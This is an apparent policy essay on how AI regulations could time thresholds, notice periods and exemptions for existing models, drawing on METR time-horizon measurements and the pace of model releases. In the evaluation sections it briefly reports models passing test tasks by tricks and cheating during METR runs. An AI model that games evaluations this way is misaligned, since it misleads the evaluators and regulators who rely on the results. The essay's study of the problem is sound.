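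An exemption for an AI model is usually worth less than one for a truck or a power plant. A coal plant can run profitably for half a century because its electricity is as good as a new plant's. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and customers move to the better ones, which have to meet the duties. An exemption is worth more for AI built into products that change more slowly. For example, an employer satisfied with an exempt hiring tool may use it for years.

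Power plants are also a closer comparison when a developer may keep updating an exempt model. Under the EU's rules for legacy models, a developer could update its model repeatedly, as utilities renewed their boilers, but only until August 2027.

Shavell's argument carries over least well to AI, because its strength depends on how much it costs to bring an existing product up to the new standard. For a hosted model, many safeguards cost about the same before release as after it. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks in June 2026 and could then apply it to every customer at once, whereas the owners of a thousand old trucks would have had to refit each one. Testing an existing model or reporting its incidents also costs little more than it would for a new one. The argument is much stronger for training data, which a developer cannot easily change after training,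 and for models whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can no longer change those copies.

The number of users also affects the harm side of Shavell's calculation. One old truck adds a small and fairly predictable amount of pollution, but an exempt model can serve millions of people, so a single flaw can do more harm than any individual truck or plant could. A refit that would be wasteful for a truck could therefore be worthwhile for a model, even at a much higher cost.

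## Notice periods and the speed of AI progress

Truck makers get four years' notice of a new emission standard because they have to design and test an engine. If a lower threshold brings an AI model under the rule, its developer has to test the model, document it, protect its weights and perhaps admit outside evaluators. The slowest documented example of this work took about seven months, and most took weeks. A notice period longer than seven months gives developers more time than the work has needed, and in the meantime more capable models can reach the market under the old rule.

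### How long the work takes

One time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evaluators first learn how the model behaves and choose the software it will use to run tools. They then start six attempts at each test task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs need one day, but software breaks and some tasks are faulty, so the evaluators often restart. Finally, reviewers look for runs where the model passed by a trick instead of doing the task.

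Evaluators can finish their work before a model's launch if they get early access. METR logged its estimate for Grok 4 eleven days after xAI announced the model, but it dated its estimate for GPT-5 one day before OpenAI's release. Some outside evaluators have had no access before release, some less than a week and some more than 20 working days.

Broader assessments take longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report on the risks of leading models between 16 February and 16 March 2026 came out on 19 May, nine weeks after that period ended. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that her METR colleagues had spent the previous few months investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact confidential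 information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A deadline for such an assessment also has to leave time for the company's review.

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for documentation but no preparation time. Signatories must have the documents ready before they release a model, and then have 14 days to answer a request from a company that builds on it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

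| Work | Who did it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon measurement | METR | At least 1 to 2 weeks |
| New misuse filter for a released model | Anthropic, June 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| New security controls, until a large training run restarted | OpenAI, August 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Risk report, after the period it covered | METR, 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Investigation of one company's research | METR, 2026 | A few months |
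| ASL-3 protections, from published plan to first use | Anthropic, 2024–25 | 7 months |

These times come from rich companies and an experienced evaluator, and some of the work was urgent. A newcomer would probably need longer. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code said in a statement posted by artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote its safety chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. If a lower threshold brought in dozens of smaller firms, the times in the table would be a poor guide to how quickly they could do the same work.

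Much of the work can overlap, so a developer needs roughly as long as the slowest item takes. It can start everything on the day of the announcement if the threshold is based on compute, but if the threshold is based on ability, it may have to run tests first to find out whether it needs months of security work.

Evaluators can also become the bottleneck. METR has limited capacity and lists three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, that it has not measured. Suppose 20 models need an outside test by the same date, each test takes two weeks, and evaluators can handle three at a time. The last results would arrive after 14 weeks. Under the EU's Code, a signatory may go without outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

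### How much abilities grow in the meantime

If an ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a notice period of L months. Over a 24-month notice period, an ability that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold.

METR's estimates of d for the time horizon depend on which years METR includes. In January 2026 METR calculated 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Metavert reports that METR's current fit for the years since 2023 is 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). The table applies the current fit and the two extremes to periods that regulators and legislators have used.

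| Period | Example | Growth if d = 89 days | Growth if d = 129 days | Growth if d = 196 days | OpenAI flagships at its recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | First US chip limit | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 | Usually none |
| 120 days | AI Diffusion Rule | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | About 2 |
| 180 days | Old wait for US computer limits | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | About 3 |
| 16 months | EU delay for hiring tools | 44 | 14 | 5.6 | 7 or 8 |
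| 24 months | EU grace period for legacy models | 295 | 51 | 13 | About 11 |
| 48 months | US truck standards | 87,000 | 2,600 | 175 | About 22 |

The last column uses OpenAI's pace between GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. In those 392 days the company released seven flagship models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol and 6 Astra), an average of 65 days apart. The count excludes specialised versions such as the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic has moved at a similar speed, releasing Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

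The growth factors mean different things for different transition rules. For a lead time, the factor is how much more capable the strongest uncovered model could become. If time horizons double every 129 days, a 180-day lead time would let developers release models with 2.6 times the time horizon of the best one available at the announcement.

The factor measures how far exempt models fall behind the newest ones during a grace period. Falling behind makes them less attractive to customers and less important to regulators. The EU's 24-month period is riskier than this suggests, because the original developer can apparently keep updating a legacy model.

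When a government loosens a limit, the factor measures how outdated the old limit becomes before the new one takes effect. Exporters of Apple's Power Mac G4 had to wait for a looser limit in 1999.

If a regulator will accept growth by a factor of G, the longest notice it can give is d × log2(G). With a doubling time of 129 days, accepting one doubling allows 129 days' notice. At that rate, the seven months that Anthropic needed for its ASL-3 protections correspond to about threefold growth.

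### How reliable the figures are

Uncertainty about the doubling time matters much more over long periods than short ones. With METR's confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, growth is 2.2-fold to 3.3-fold over 180 days and 25-fold to 130-fold over 24 months.

Independent analysts get similar doubling times from METR's data. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). However, as its title suggests, more than one growth curve fits the data, and those curves can diverge widely over four years. The 48-month row therefore shows only what the formula gives if the trend holds.

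The choice of test tasks affects the estimated doubling time more than the statistics do. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two sets of models largely overlapped. The growth implied over 24 months rose from 21-fold to 48-fold.

Progress could also speed up during the notice period. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate uses a different scale from the time horizon, so it cannot simply replace d. For illustration, if the doubling time were 129 days for the first half of a 16-month period and half that for the second, growth would be about 51-fold, compared with 14-fold if the doubling time stayed at 129 days.

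However, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train for them. A notice period based on METR's software tasks could therefore be too short for a rule about persuasion or biology, for example.

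A 14-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 14 times as dangerous. One reason is that some tenfold increases are much easier than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Another is that most harmful uses of AI are not software tasks of a particular length.

Even specialists find it hard to forecast AI progress a year ahead. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By 5 March, seven weeks later, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Legislators who choose a 16-month period have to guess what the duties will need to cover when it ends.

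### Four ways to limit the exposure

Suppose again that a legislature announces on 1 July that its threshold will fall to a 20-hour time horizon on 1 January, and exempts existing models. A developer released a 30-hour model in May and releases a 45-hour model in October. The table shows how the choice of exemption affects the two models.

| Exemption | 30-hour model, May | 45-hour model, October |
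|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the start date, 1 January | Exempt | Exempt |
| Cut-off on the announcement date, 1 July | Exempt | Covered from 1 January |
| Cut-off on 1 January, ending at the next update | Exempt until updated | Exempt until updated |
| Cut-off on 1 January, only for models below 40 hours | Exempt | Covered from 1 January |

A fourth option changes the length of the notice instead of the exemption.

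The legislature could set the notice at one doubling time, which at 129 days would bring the start date forward to 7 November. The growth tolerated during the notice period would then stay the same as progress speeds up or slows down. This extends Heim and Koessler's idea of a threshold that adjusts automatically, whereas the EU and US rules in the earlier table all fix their periods in advance.

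The weakness of setting the notice period at one doubling time is that someone has to estimate the doubling time. METR's figures would give 89, 129 or 196 days depending on the years included, and its change of tasks in January would have shortened the notice by 34 days without any official deciding to do so. A statute would need to specify who makes the estimate and which ability, success rate and years it uses. It would also need to fix the length of notice when the threshold change is announced, so that developers could plan, and set a minimum. If the doubling time fell to 60 days, one doubling would be far too little notice for security work that takes seven months. The legislature could then require incident reports immediately, tests after a few weeks and the full security measures later.

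An exemption can end at the next update, which is roughly how the EU's high-risk exemption and California's transparency reports already work. Because AI develops quickly, this kind of exemption is short for a model that its developer keeps improving. But it does little about a developer that leaves the old model alone and sells its improvements as a new product, as OpenAI did about every 65 days.

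The exemption can also discourage safety work, since even a new misuse filter might count as an update. Legislators could exclude safety fixes, but developers would then label as many changes as possible "safety fixes". A final expiry date would limit the damage in both cases.

Setting the cut-off at the announcement date removes the reward for rushing. At OpenAI's pace, about three flagship models would come out during a 180-day lead time. All three would be exempt if the cut-off were the start date, but none would be if it were the announcement date. The US savings clause of October 2022 and California's rule on city ordinances had similarly early cut-offs.

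It is hard to decide which event counts as the announcement. The EU's 2026 amendments took eight months to go from proposal to provisional deal to publication. If legislators count from the proposal, developers have to plan around a text that may change. If they count from publication, a company that has followed the negotiations has months to rush out a model before the cut-off. A company that was close to finishing a model on the chosen date also loses the exemption, even if it never tried to beat the rule. The October model is still free of the new duties until January, because the cut-off affects only what happens after the start date.

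An exemption can be capped by ability, so that a model is exempt only if it is both old and below a second, higher threshold. The legislature then knows the greatest ability that can remain exempt, however long the notice lasts. The drawback is that high abilities are hard to measure. METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this example sets the cap at 16 hours. The horizons below are METR's, as listed by Metavert.

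| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Best estimate below 16 hours | Whole interval below 16 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | Yes | Yes | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | Yes | Yes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | Yes | No | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | No | No | 3.1 hours |

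Opus 4.6 is exempt if the legislature uses the best estimate, but covered if it requires near-certainty before exempting a model. Opus 4.6 ranks well above Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success but below it at 80%, so a cap between 70 and 90 minutes at 80% success would exempt Opus 4.6 and cover Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Cheating by models makes these estimates less certain. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lowest and highest estimates differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the current rate. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A cap would also give developers a reason to want poor results, so they should not choose the tests or run them alone.

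Comparing one model with another may work better than an absolute cap. METR (2026) notes that the error is somewhat smaller when models are compared with each other, because their results tend to move together. Under the EU's Code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly on the basis of comparable benchmark results. A legislature could likewise exempt an older model that is no more capable than a named model whose developer has met all the duties. There might be no such model when a new rule takes effect, so the exemption would have to wait until a developer complied.
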